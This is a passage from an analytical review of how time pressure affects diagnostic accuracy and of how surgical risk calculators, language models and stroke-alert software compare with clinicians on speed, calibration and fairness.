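Experiments give better evidence about haste because researchers can decide who has to hurry. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016), Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues gave eight written cases to 42 senior internal medicine residents in Saudi Arabia. After each case, 23 of the residents received a message that they were behind schedule. These residents averaged 96 seconds per case and scored 0.33 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others averaged 152 seconds and scored 0.51.

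If these scores carried over to treatment decisions, deciding 56 seconds faster would have lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. That would be worthwhile only if each minute of delay did at least about a fifth as much harm as a wrong decision, and very few conditions worsen that fast.

Telling doctors they are running late may impair their diagnoses, apart from the effect of having less time. In a later experiment, reported in *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2018) found that residents under pressure felt more stress and thought of fewer plausible alternative diagnoses, and concluded that both effects lowered accuracy. Weighing the alternatives carefully can't make up for failing to think of the correct diagnosis.

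Geoffrey Norman, Jonathan Sherbino, Sandra Monteiro and their colleagues in Canada have found that haste has much less effect. In one of their experiments, which Alqahtani summarises in *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic performance*, they told one group of residents diagnosing 20 cases to be fast but accurate, and a second group to be slow and careful. The two groups were equally accurate.

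Monteiro and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors. According to *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, the fast group had less time and imagined working quickly in an emergency department. The emergency physicians were more accurate than the less experienced doctors, but the fast conditions did not reproduce the harm Alqahtani and colleagues had found.

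The two sets of results may be compatible, because a doctor's accuracy may already have levelled off at their usual pace. Taking more care would then add little, while working much faster than usual could make them much less accurate. The experiments also used different cases and participants, so this explanation is a guess.

Sherbino and colleagues reported in 2012 that residents' quicker diagnoses were more often right. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, likewise found that 117 residents reached correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones. These findings don't show that hurrying helps, because people answer easy cases quickly and correctly but spend longer on hard ones and still get many wrong. Only an experiment that changes the time spent on the same cases can separate the effect of time from the difficulty of the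 case.

### The wording of a case

Emergency doctors usually learn about a case from someone else's description, and its wording can matter as much as time pressure. Monick and Zhang (2025) tested the effects of both on 39 emergency physicians in the Philadelphia area in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*. The physicians read about a patient with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and listed their three most likely diagnoses.

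One version of the case opened with familiar cues such as recent surgery, "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same facts through the text and described the last two as blood-tinged sputum and a heart rate of 110. Some physicians also had a 62-second countdown to read the case.

The wording significantly affected whether physicians listed an embolism at all. Those who had the countdown worked faster, but it did not significantly affect whether they listed one. Among the 32 who listed an embolism, those under time pressure had 13 times the odds of putting it first, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 121, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. Putting an embolism first isn't clearly a mistake, because an emergency doctor has good reason to think first of a condition that could kill the patient within hours.

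The study had too few participants to rule out an important effect of time pressure on whether doctors think of the diagnosis. Monick and Zhang had also planned to use a second case, of interstitial lung disease, but only 9% of the physicians identified it, compared with 52% in the New Zealand study that supplied the cases.

Two other studies suggest that a busy setting does not always harm reasoning. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes three experiments in which interruptions had no detectable effect, including one with 30 emergency medicine residents under time pressure. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents' reasoning through 55 cases. The residents looked for about eight pieces of information and considered about three diagnoses whether or not they felt short of time. But they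 felt time pressure in only 11 cases, and self-reported time pressure is a weaker test than a deadline set by researchers.

Most of these experiments also leave out the work of gathering information. A written case already contains the findings that someone else thought important, but a doctor who hurries at the bedside may never ask the question or do the examination that would reveal them. The out-of-hours general practitioners described their work as "firefighting". They dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information and made sure the patient had a reliable way to get further help. This may be a sensible use of a few minutes when a diagnosis can wait.

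### Hurried reasoning or missing knowledge?

Giving doctors more time should make them more accurate if haste causes most errors, but if most errors come from missing knowledge, extra time should help only when doctors can use it to find something out.

An experiment in Alqahtani's thesis provides some evidence that missing knowledge contributes to diagnostic errors. Thirty-seven residents diagnosed four straightforward and four complex cases, and some of them saw coloured bars on the screen that made them appear to be falling behind. The bars did not make them work faster, so the experiment provides little evidence about time pressure. Both groups spent almost twice as long on the complex cases as on the straightforward ones, but scored about 0.25 on them, compared with 0.8. Only one resident correctly diagnosed a case of septic shock from pneumonia. Alqahtani concluded that extra reasoning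 could not make up for knowledge that the residents lacked.

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* tested how time pressure affects people who can look up answers to clinical questions. Participants first answered 16 questions unaided and without a time limit. They got about a third right, which is what guessing would achieve with three possible answers to each question. They then answered with the help of a search system for medical literature. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points among those under low time pressure and by 10 among those under high pressure. More time helped these participants mainly when they could look things up.

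After seeing the results of their 2016 experiment, Alqahtani and colleagues ran a further analysis, in which time pressure reduced accuracy only when cases were not too difficult and the doctors had an intermediate level of expertise. This is plausible, since an expert recognises an ordinary case at once and a novice can't solve a hard one at any speed. But patterns found after the fact often fail to reappear in later studies, and the experiment's 42 participants are too few to divide into groups with much confidence.

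If the doctor treating the woman with the stroke knows the signs but has read the scan in a hurry, a second look may be worth a minute or two. If the doctor can't interpret the scan, that time is better used to reach someone who can.

Some doubtful decisions fit neither explanation. Filiberto and colleagues asked 50 surgeons and surgical trainees about a man whose severely inflamed gallbladder was causing his organs to fail. Respondents could recommend removing the gallbladder or draining it through the skin. With drainage, 62% gave him less than an even chance of recovering within 30 days, compared with 38% for removal. Yet only 32% were likely to recommend removal.

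Filiberto and colleagues suspect that surgeons chose drainage to avoid causing complications themselves, a motive that more time to decide would not remove. But the survey's highest category for the risk of a serious complication was "more than 20%", and this was the most common answer for both treatments. A surgeon who expected a risk of 25% from drainage and 60% from surgery would have given the same answer for both, and would have had a good reason to prefer drainage.

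### Structured reflection

Structured reflection gives a doctor something specific to do with extra time. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then names the alternatives, does the same for each, and ranks all the diagnoses. This can bring out knowledge that the doctor has but did not use.

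In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte found that reflection improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but made no difference in simple ones. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) found that residents who had recently seen a similar-looking disease were inclined to diagnose it again, and that reflection reduced this error.

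The surgical trial in the review by Aylmore and colleagues gave orthopaedic residents cases with an incorrect referral diagnosis. Confirmation bias affected 26.3% of their initial diagnoses and 19.5% of their final ones, after reflection. If residents who abandoned the referral diagnosis could still choose another wrong one, accuracy rose by at most the 6.8 percentage points by which bias fell.

In practice, most referrals are presumably right. If one in ten is wrong, and reflection changes nothing when the referral is correct, the gain falls to at most 0.7 points. With the same invented values for harm and delay as in the earlier examples, that gain justifies less than a minute and a half of reflection, which is probably too little for the whole exercise. Reflection is worth much more time when a doctor already has grounds to doubt the referral.

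Monick and Zhang consider guided reflection the most promising remedy for biased diagnosis, though they call for more research. They note that some strategies meant to force doctors to reconsider have failed to reduce errors.

### Noticing when to slow down

In *Slowing Down When You Should* (2007), the Toronto surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues proposed that good surgical judgment depends on moving from routine, largely automatic action to effortful attention when a case requires it. An experienced surgeon can do much of an operation without deliberating over each movement, which leaves attention free to notice when something is wrong.

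Moulton's group later interviewed surgeons and watched them operate. Surgeons planned some of their slowdowns. For instance, a surgeon might know from the scans that a tumour lay close to a major vessel, and prepare to take more care there. Other slowdowns were responses to something unexpected, such as bleeding or anatomy that didn't look right. Surgeons sometimes stopped altogether, but they also asked for quiet, broke off a conversation or concentrated more intently while they kept operating. The researchers used the term "drifting" for carrying on with the routine when the situation called for more attention.

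A surgeon's average speed doesn't show whether they slow down when it matters. Suppose that the anatomy is misleading in 5 of 100 gallbladder operations. One surgeon spends an extra ten minutes on each of those five, while another spends an extra 30 seconds on all 100. Both add 50 minutes in total, but the first adds all of it to operations where the extra time could prevent an injury. A general instruction to slow down produces something closer to the second pattern, which may be one reason such instructions have so little effect in experiments.

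A surgeon has to notice a warning before responding to it. Aylmore and colleagues describe a randomised study of 73 surgeons, who often missed things outside the narrow area they were concentrating on and missed more as their mental load increased. A surgeon rushing to control bleeding may therefore be least likely to notice a second problem. Confidence may also keep surgeons from noticing warnings. In a survey of 242 orthopaedic surgeons, 83% rated themselves above average as diagnosticians, and none rated themselves below average.

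Atul Gawande, a surgeon who worked on the malpractice study that Harvard Medical School describes, said that saving more lives requires understanding "why experienced surgeons doing routine operations have complications". Moulton's account of how surgeons regulate their attention offers one possible answer, but it is based on interviews and observation and does not measure how many injuries this prevents.

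Surgeons who insist on the critical view of safety stop to check the anatomy before they cut, even when nothing seems unusual. This planned pause matters most when a surgeon has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct, because that surgeon may see no other reason to stop.

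## What a machine recommendation adds, and in what sense it is unbiased

Software seems like a safeguard against a surgeon's mistaken first impression because it has no first impression of its own, and people who favour it sometimes call it "unbiased". That can mean that it is free of human weaknesses such as fatigue and anchoring, that it gives the same answer every time it receives the same case, or that its errors don't fall systematically on some groups of patients, such as women, Black patients or people transferred from another hospital.

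Software can meet one of these standards and fail another. A calculator that gave every patient a 5% risk of death would never tire and would be consistent, but it would understate the danger to frail patients. Testing the claims requires some knowledge of how the software reaches its answer.

### How POTTER turns patient data into a risk

POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) is a phone application that estimates a patient's chance of dying or having a complication within 30 days of an emergency operation. Its developers introduced it in *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018). They trained it on data from emergency surgery patients from 2007 to 2013 in NSQIP, the American College of Surgeons' database of surgical results. In *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator*, Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues (2023) put the number of patients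 at nearly 400,000.

POTTER works through a decision tree. Suppose the frail man's tumour has blocked his bowel, and his surgeon opens the application. The branches in this example are invented. The surgeon enters the man's age, 84. For a patient that old, the next question is about albumin, a blood protein that is often low in serious illness. For a patient of 30, it might have been about the white cell count. The man's albumin is low, so the next question is whether he needs help with daily activities. After a few more answers, the surgeon reaches the end of a branch. If 200 of the training patients had the same answers and 70 of them died, the man's estimated risk of death is 35%.

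According to *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections*, this branching lets the findings interact. A simple additive score gives low albumin the same number of points for every patient, whereas in a tree it can count for a lot in a man of 84 and hardly at all in a woman of 30.

All patients who reach the end of the same branch get the same estimate, however much they differ in other ways. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that POTTER doesn't use scans or arterial blood gases, because NSQIP doesn't record them. The surgeon has seen the scan and the patient, and so has information that the estimate leaves out.

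MySurgeryRisk, developed at the University of Florida, takes its inputs directly from the electronic health record. Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022) tested several versions in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*. The best one used 135 inputs and combined the results of many decision trees, so it is harder to follow than POTTER because no single branch produces the answer. The application lists the three inputs that contributed most to each estimate, but Ren and colleagues warn that these inputs may not have caused the complication. For example, low albumin could raise a patient's estimated risk even if giving albumin would not lower the actual risk.

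### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to the patients who later have the bad outcome. Researchers usually measure it with the C-statistic, or area under the curve. When the outcome is death, the C-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, call 0.7 acceptable, 0.8 excellent and 0.9 outstanding.

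Calibration is how closely the estimates match what happens. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with an estimated risk of 20% will have the outcome. Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, mean calibration, which is the average estimate divided by the actual rate. A value above 1 means the estimates were too high overall.

Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration. Halving all of POTTER's estimates would keep the patients in the same order, so the C-statistic wouldn't change. But the frail man's estimated risk would fall from 35% to 17.5%, and he might agree to an operation he would otherwise have refused. Mean calibration can mislead too, because overestimates for healthy patients can cancel out underestimates for frail ones.

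A model with a high C-statistic can also raise many false alarms. In *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Florida software with records from 14 institutions, covering 508,097 hospital stays with major surgery. For death in hospital, the C-statistic was 0.95. With the cutoff the researchers chose, the software classed 91% of the patients who died as high-risk. But because fewer than 1% of all patients died, only about 4% of the high-risk group did, so a "high-risk" label doesn't mean that a patient will probably die.

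### Surgeons' estimates and the models' estimates

Surgeons often estimate risk by mentally combining what they know about a patient, which researchers call gestalt. Yang and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of such estimates, covering 33,657 patients. For death soon after surgery, surgeons' C-statistics ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In every study, at least one scoring tool discriminated better than the surgeons, but where tools did better, their average advantage was only 0.05.

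Even that small advantage may be overstated. One study tested every available tool for predicting death after leg amputation, and with enough tools, one is likely to beat the surgeons by luck. Some researchers also tested a new tool on the patients they had used to build it. In one of these studies, the tool's advantage was no longer statistically significant in a separate group of patients. For complications in general, the tools had better discrimination than the surgeons in five studies and worse in two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

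Surgeons' clearest weakness was calibration. They overestimated the risk of death in five of the six studies where this could be calculated. Part of the overestimation may come from questions that didn't specify a time frame. In one study of 5,099 heart surgery patients, surgeons gave a single estimate with no time frame. It was 1.64 times the actual death rate at 30 days but 0.76 times the rate at one year. Surgeons who were thinking about the patient's next six months would look too pessimistic at 30 days even if their six-month estimates were accurate.

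Only three studies in the review separated urgent operations from planned ones. In one, surgeons overestimated the risk of planned operations by 29% and underestimated that of emergencies by 21%. In another, they overestimated both. In the third, surgeons were worse at distinguishing patients who would have complications from those who wouldn't in urgent cases (C-statistic 0.65) than in planned ones (0.71). This fits the idea that surgeons judge worse when they have less time and information, but three studies with different methods can't establish it.

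There are two direct comparisons of surgeons with POTTER, each with 150 emergency patients. El Moheb, Gebran and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery*, turned the records of real patients in Boston into written cases. They then randomised 30 surgeons to estimate the outcomes with or without POTTER's predictions. The C-statistics were:

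| Outcome | Surgeons alone | POTTER alone | Surgeons shown POTTER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 0.841 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Ventilator dependence | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.834 |
| Bleeding needing transfusion | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.712 |

POTTER alone predicted every outcome better than the unaided surgeons except septic shock, where the two were about equal. Surgeons who saw its predictions did worse than POTTER alone on all five outcomes. The difference in calibration was larger. Yang and colleagues report that the surgeons' average estimate of the risk of death in this study was 2.19 times the actual rate, while POTTER's was 0.98 times. But the surgeons had only a written summary and could not examine the patients, which removed one of their main advantages.

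In *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators*, Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues (2022) asked 17 surgeons in Pittsburgh to estimate risks for patients they were about to operate on. For death, the C-statistic was 0.843 for the surgeons and 0.848 for the POTTER risk calculator. With only 23 deaths, a difference that small is not meaningful. The surgeons were better at predicting kidney failure (0.801 against 0.722). Their estimates for abdominal infection were little better than chance (0.514), and POTTER's were not much better (0.625).

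Huckaby and colleagues also concluded that both the surgeons and POTTER underestimated the risk of death, but they compared the actual death rate with the median estimate. If nine patients each have a true risk of 2% and a tenth has a risk of 82%, a perfect forecaster's median estimate would be 2%, while the expected death rate would be 10%. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the forecaster had underestimated the risk fivefold.

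In Brazil, Ribeiro and colleagues found a C-statistic of 0.887 for POTTER among 194 patients, but did not report calibration. A quarter of these patients had appendicitis, which is rarely fatal, so part of the task was distinguishing them from much sicker patients. In Pittsburgh, only 5% of the operations were keyhole appendix removals, so ranking the patients was probably harder. The same software can therefore have different C-statistics at two hospitals without being better or worse for a given patient.

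Much of the favourable evidence on POTTER comes from its developers. One of them, Haytham Kaafarani, co-wrote the Boston and Brazilian studies, as well as a two-institution study described in the American College of Surgeons' *Surgeons Discuss the Efficacy and User Friendliness of the POTTER Calculator* (2025). The Pittsburgh study, which none of the developers co-wrote, is the one in which POTTER had almost no advantage.

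MySurgeryRisk did not clearly beat surgeons either. In 2022, Ren and colleagues compared its predictions with surgeons' predictions in 100 cases. It discriminated much better for blood clots in the veins (0.92 against 0.60). For the other seven complications, the differences went in both directions and none was statistically significant. If the eight comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the clot result about 15% of the time.

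Combining the surgeon's estimate with the tool's seems more promising than choosing between them. In the five studies that tried this, the combined estimate's C-statistic was on average 0.07 higher than the surgeon's and 0.04 higher than the tool's. The improvement over the tool suggests that the surgeon's estimate contains information the tool misses. However, the gains are small, and in one study the researchers tuned the combined model on the same patients they used to test it.

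Surgeons may also improve if they learn how their patients fared. In another study in the review, their C-statistic for complications rose from 0.78 to 0.90 after researchers told them the outcomes of a first set of patients. Only 24 surgeons made most of those predictions, and the second set of patients may have been easier to predict. Still, the rise was more than twice the tools' average advantage.

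### What would happen without the operation

POTTER estimates the frail man's risk of dying after surgery. To decide whether to operate, he and his surgeon also need to know his risk of dying without it:

reduction in risk = risk without surgery − risk with surgery

Suppose POTTER estimates his risk of death with surgery at 35%. That estimate doesn't depend on what would happen to him without surgery. If 90% of patients like him would die without an operation, surgery lowers his risk by 55 percentage points. If a less invasive treatment would leave him with a risk of 30%, surgery raises it by 5 points.

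The training data can't supply the missing number, because they contain only patients who had surgery. When Ren and colleagues built the 2026 version of MySurgeryRisk, they likewise excluded patients who did not have a major operation. Huckaby and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison left out patients who declined surgery or whose surgeons did not offer it. Estimating the effect of operating would require a randomised trial, or a comparison of patients who did and didn't have surgery that accounts for why surgeons operated on some and not others.

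Surgeons' choices can also distort the estimate of risk with surgery. Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded data. Surgeons operate on the 40 who look robust, and 10% of them die. The other 60 look weaker, and 40% of them would have died if operated on. A model trained on the results would estimate a 10% risk for anyone with these data, although the risk across all 100 is 28%. If the frail man is someone most surgeons would have turned down, the model may be badly wrong about him, and no test on patients who had surgery would reveal the error.

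For the same reason, a C-statistic can't be used as *a*, the break-even rule's probability that an instant recommendation is right. A model may rank patients almost perfectly by their risk after surgery and still not show which of them should have the operation. A recommendation to operate also depends on what the patient would be willing to endure to live longer, which no database of outcomes contains.

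### Fatigue, anchoring and framing

POTTER is a fixed calculator, so it gives the same estimate at four in the morning as at noon, and the death of the last patient has no effect on the next estimate. But such software can lose accuracy over the years as patients and treatments change. In 2022, Ren and colleagues found that their software's C-statistic for predicting a prolonged stay in intensive care was 0.92 in the patients used to develop it and 0.89 in later patients. For death within 30 days, the decline was not statistically significant.

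A risk calculator can't anchor on a first impression, but its inputs may depend on someone who has. In the 2026 version of MySurgeryRisk, the most important input for predicting each complication was the type of operation, which the surgeon chooses after deciding what is wrong. If the surgeon has anchored on the wrong diagnosis, the software will calculate the risk of the wrong operation, perhaps accurately, and won't alert the surgeon to the error.

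Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, and their answers depend on the wording of a case as well as its facts. Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro clinical cases designed to provoke ten known biases. In a lung cancer case, the models recommended surgery 75% of the time when its results were presented as survival rates, but 12% of the time when the same results were presented as death rates.

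The order of the facts also affected the models' diagnoses. They always listed pulmonary embolism as a possibility when the case opened with coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. Monick and Zhang found a similar weakness in emergency physicians, whose likelihood of considering an embolism depended on how the case was worded.

Wang and Redelmeier concluded that most of these biases were larger than those earlier researchers had found in people. Their prompts told the models to answer as particular clinicians, which may have encouraged human-like mistakes. Both models are also long out of date, so the results can't show how a current model would behave. They do show that a machine's recommendations can be affected by framing. Developers would have to test each new model by rewording the same case and checking whether the answer changes.

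### The same answer to the same case

Surgeons often disagree about the same patient, as in the survey of 767 surgeons who gave different answers to the same written cases. In *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery*, three surgeons used preoperative forms to estimate patients' risk of complications. For patients who had no complications, the median estimate was 45% for one surgeon and 55% for the other two. One of the two surgeons at 55% had the same median estimate for patients who did have complications.

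POTTER always returns the same number for the same inputs, but two doctors may enter different inputs for the same patient. One might record that the frail man lives independently, while the other counts his daughter's help with washing. If a blood result is missing, someone must decide what to enter in its place. Huckaby and colleagues ran a separate analysis that filled such gaps with normal values. Small differences can also matter. If a tree divides patients at an albumin of 3.0, results of 2.9 and 3.1 lead to different branches, although the patients may be equally ill.

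Ren and colleagues plan to retrain MySurgeryRisk every year, which could also change the estimate for the same patient. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question even on the same day.

Consistency is useful only if the answers are good. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on questions in obstetrics and gynaecology. GPT-3.5 was among the models rated fully consistent across languages and time conditions, but it got only 65% of the questions right. A consistent error is also harder to correct with a second opinion. If a surgeon misjudges a patient's risk, a second surgeon may judge it better, but a second hospital that uses the same software will get the same wrong answer.

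### Which patients bear the errors

In the best-known case of unfair medical software, the developers chose the wrong thing to predict. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

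Some of the outcomes that surgical models predict could cause the same problem. Death is hard to mislabel, but admission to intensive care, which MySurgeryRisk predicts, depends partly on what clinicians decide and whether a bed is free. If doctors were slower to send some patients there, the model would predict a lower risk for them. It would still look accurate in testing, because the test data would contain the same decisions.

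In 2022, Ren and colleagues wrote that people had questioned the fairness of surgical risk calculators, including their own, but that nobody had formally tested it. In the 2026 study, they reported results by sex, race and age, and described the model's performance as slightly better for women, younger patients and patients who were not African American. For some complications, the model's sensitivity was lower for African American patients, meaning it missed a larger share of those who developed the complication.

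Other measures in that study pointed the opposite way. When the software classed African American patients as high-risk, it was right at least as often as it was for other patients. This doesn't show that it treated them better, because the figure also depends on how common complications are in each group. Suppose software catches 90% of complications and correctly clears 85% of patients without them, in both groups. If 10% of a group have complications, 40% of those classed as high-risk will have them, compared with 24% in a group where only 5% do. Calibration within each group would be more informative, because it would show whether a predicted risk of 20% means the same thing for a Black patient as for a white one.

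Differences other than race and sex also matter. The 2026 model was less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals, patients whose body chemistry was already badly disturbed, and patients who had minor procedures with intensive monitoring. The first two groups probably include many emergencies, so the software may be least reliable when surgeons have the least time to check it. Ren and colleagues suggest that important details get lost when transferred patients' records move between hospitals.

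A model can also predict poorly for patients unlike those in its training data. POTTER was trained on NSQIP patients, and 46% of the patients in the Brazilian study were Black or mixed-race. POTTER's good result in that study is reassuring, but only 20 of the 194 patients died, too few to compare its accuracy between groups.

None of this makes surgeons fairer than software. A hospital choosing between them needs to know how often each is wrong about the same groups of patients. This is easier to measure for the software, because anyone with the records can run it on thousands of past patients and count the errors in each group.

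### Speed and accuracy

A risk model calculates almost instantly, so most of the delay comes from collecting its inputs. According to Ren and colleagues, POTTER seldom needs more than ten inputs, which a surgeon types in by hand. That takes a minute or two if the blood results are back and much longer if they aren't. MySurgeryRisk needs no typing, but it uses records from the year before the operation, and the hospital may have few of these for a new patient who arrives by ambulance.

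A language model can work from a short description of the case, which makes it easier to use in an emergency. PERFORM tested such models with and without a time limit. Martinelli and colleagues gave 60 multiple-choice questions to eight models and to 24 residents at the University of Messina in Italy. Forty of the questions were untimed and 20 had a time limit:

| | Untimed questions | Timed questions | Difference |
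| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 76.9% | 67.5% | 9.4 points |
| Residents | 73.2% | 49.6% | 23.6 points |

Martinelli and colleagues present this as evidence that language models withstand time pressure better than doctors. But a time limit on an exam doesn't affect a language model unless someone limits how much it can compute or write. A simpler explanation for the models' lower score is that the 20 timed questions were harder.

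The study's analysis seems to rely on this explanation. To allow for harder questions, the researchers multiplied the residents' timed score by a "difficulty factor" of 1.139, which raised it to 56.5%. The factor equals 76.9 divided by 67.5. If it came from the models' scores, the researchers attributed the models' whole decline to harder questions, so their analysis cannot show how time pressure affected the models. The residents' score still fell by about 17 points after this adjustment, which suggests that the time limit hurt them, unless the timed questions were especially hard for people.

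Using the same questions in both conditions would have settled the matter. According to the paper's discussion, participants did answer the same questions with and without a time limit. But the methods section describes 40 untimed questions and 20 timed ones, and the total of 1,920 answers matches 32 participants answering 60 questions once each. The residents' scores are also inconsistent, since the scores by year of training average about 55% while the paper gives an overall figure of 65%.

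PERFORM also compared a quick model with a slower one. OpenAI's o1-preview worked through a problem in intermediate steps before it answered, while GPT-4o answered directly. The slower model scored 90.0% and the quicker one 86.7%, a difference of two correct answers out of 60 questions, which could easily be luck. If the difference were real and carried over to treatment decisions, then under the harm and delay values from the earlier examples it would justify a wait of nearly seven minutes, far longer than such a model usually needs. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A proper test would give a quick model and a slower one the same acute cases and record how long each took and how often it was right.

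Like the written cases in the experiments on doctors, exam questions leave out the work of gathering information. They also list the correct answer among the choices. A multiple-choice score counts all errors equally, although missing a ruptured ectopic pregnancy is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The models' training data may also have included similar questions. Martinelli and colleagues added unusual answer choices to reduce this risk, but acknowledge they could not rule it out.

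In PERFORM, the questions that the three best models got wrong tended to be ones that residents also got wrong, with a correlation of 0.67. Some questions may just have been hard or badly written. But if the same pattern holds for real patients, a doctor checking a model's answer will be least able to help when the model is wrong. The share of errors caught, d in the earlier formula, would then be lower than the doctor's overall accuracy suggests.

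## Faster alerts for stroke, heart attack, sepsis and cardiac arrest

An alert is meant to get someone thinking about the patient sooner. It benefits the patient only if the software detects a possible problem, a message reaches someone who can act on it, that person confirms the finding, and treatment starts earlier than it would have without the message. Detection and notification mostly replace time spent waiting, but confirming the finding requires thought.

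Time saved at one step can be lost at the next. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* cites a study in which radiologists' reports arrived no sooner when software flagged possible bleeding in the brain.

### A randomised trial of stroke alerts

Most studies of stroke alerts compare patients treated before a hospital installed the software with patients treated afterwards. But hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster, so treatment times might have fallen anyway. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, addressed this problem with a stepped-wedge trial. Every hospital eventually gets the software, but at different times and in a random order, so researchers can compare hospitals that have it with hospitals still waiting.

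Four stroke centres in the Houston area switched on Viz.AI's alerts one at a time, six weeks apart. The order was random except that the main academic hospital went last, because it had many trainees to prepare. The software analysed scans at all four hospitals from the start, but staff received no alerts until their hospital's start date. From then on, the result reached their phones about five minutes after the scan, in an app that also showed the images and had a group chat.

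The trial included 243 patients who arrived through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy, 140 before the switch and 103 after it. Door-to-groin time, the time from arrival to the arterial puncture that begins clot removal, fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), adjusting for age, sex and stroke severity. The median before the switch was 100 minutes.

Most of the time saved came after the first scan, when an alert could help. The time from that scan to the start of the procedure fell by 9.8 minutes. The time to the clot-dissolving drug did not change significantly. Doctors can decide on that drug from the plain scan, without waiting for the angiogram.

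The software probably saved time mostly by reducing waiting. Alerts often arrived before the images appeared on the hospital's viewing system, and the group chat made it easier for several teams to prepare at once. But Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested the alert, image viewer and chat as a package, so they could not say which mattered. They also suggest that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could follow each case on their phones. They did not report how long specialists spent examining the scans, so some of the 11 minutes saved may have been time the specialists would otherwise have spent thinking.

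In a later analysis of the same trial, *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms*, Ebirim, Le and Samaha (2026) measured how staff used the app. Door-to-groin time was 2.6 minutes shorter for each additional chat comment per patient, but the number of people using the app made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that staff saved time by coordinating with each other. However, nobody randomised how much staff wrote, and teams that already worked well may also have posted more.

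At 90 days, 42% of the patients treated after the switch were functionally independent, compared with 32% of those treated before. The difference was far from statistically significant, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 and a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0. These results are compatible with the software greatly helping recovery or considerably harming it. The interval is surprisingly wide for 243 patients, which suggests that the researchers had 90-day results for only some of them.

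Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a statistically significant drop. The 11 minutes saved are unlikely to explain it. At the rates that Legere and Dassen and their colleagues report, saving that much time should make between 0.8 and 1.7 more patients in every hundred independent. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, though they note that fewer of the later patients had a clot in the internal carotid artery, the main supply to the front of the brain. The later patients also had slightly less visible damage on their first scans.

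Before-and-after studies have produced larger effects. Dantas, Ribeiro and colleagues pooled eight studies with 984 patients in *Can Artificial Intelligence to Detect Large Vessel Occlusion Improve Patient Care?* and found an average saving of 25 minutes. Patients whose doctors had the software also had 58% higher odds of independence. If 35% of patients would otherwise have been independent, 58% higher odds would mean about 46%. At the same published rates, saving 25 minutes should add only two to four percentage points. Either the software helped in some way other than speed, or the patients in the two groups differed. The confidence interval for the odds ratio started at 1.01, so the true effect on independence could be close to zero.

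### Patients who need a transfer

The Houston trial excluded 158 patients whom another hospital had transferred for treatment, according to Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues. Transferred patients often have the most waiting time that could be cut. In *AI‐based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision*, Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues studied 95 patients from five small Polish stroke units that could not send scans electronically. The patients spent a median of 104 minutes in the first hospital, and nearly half of that time passed between the angiogram and the decision to treat.

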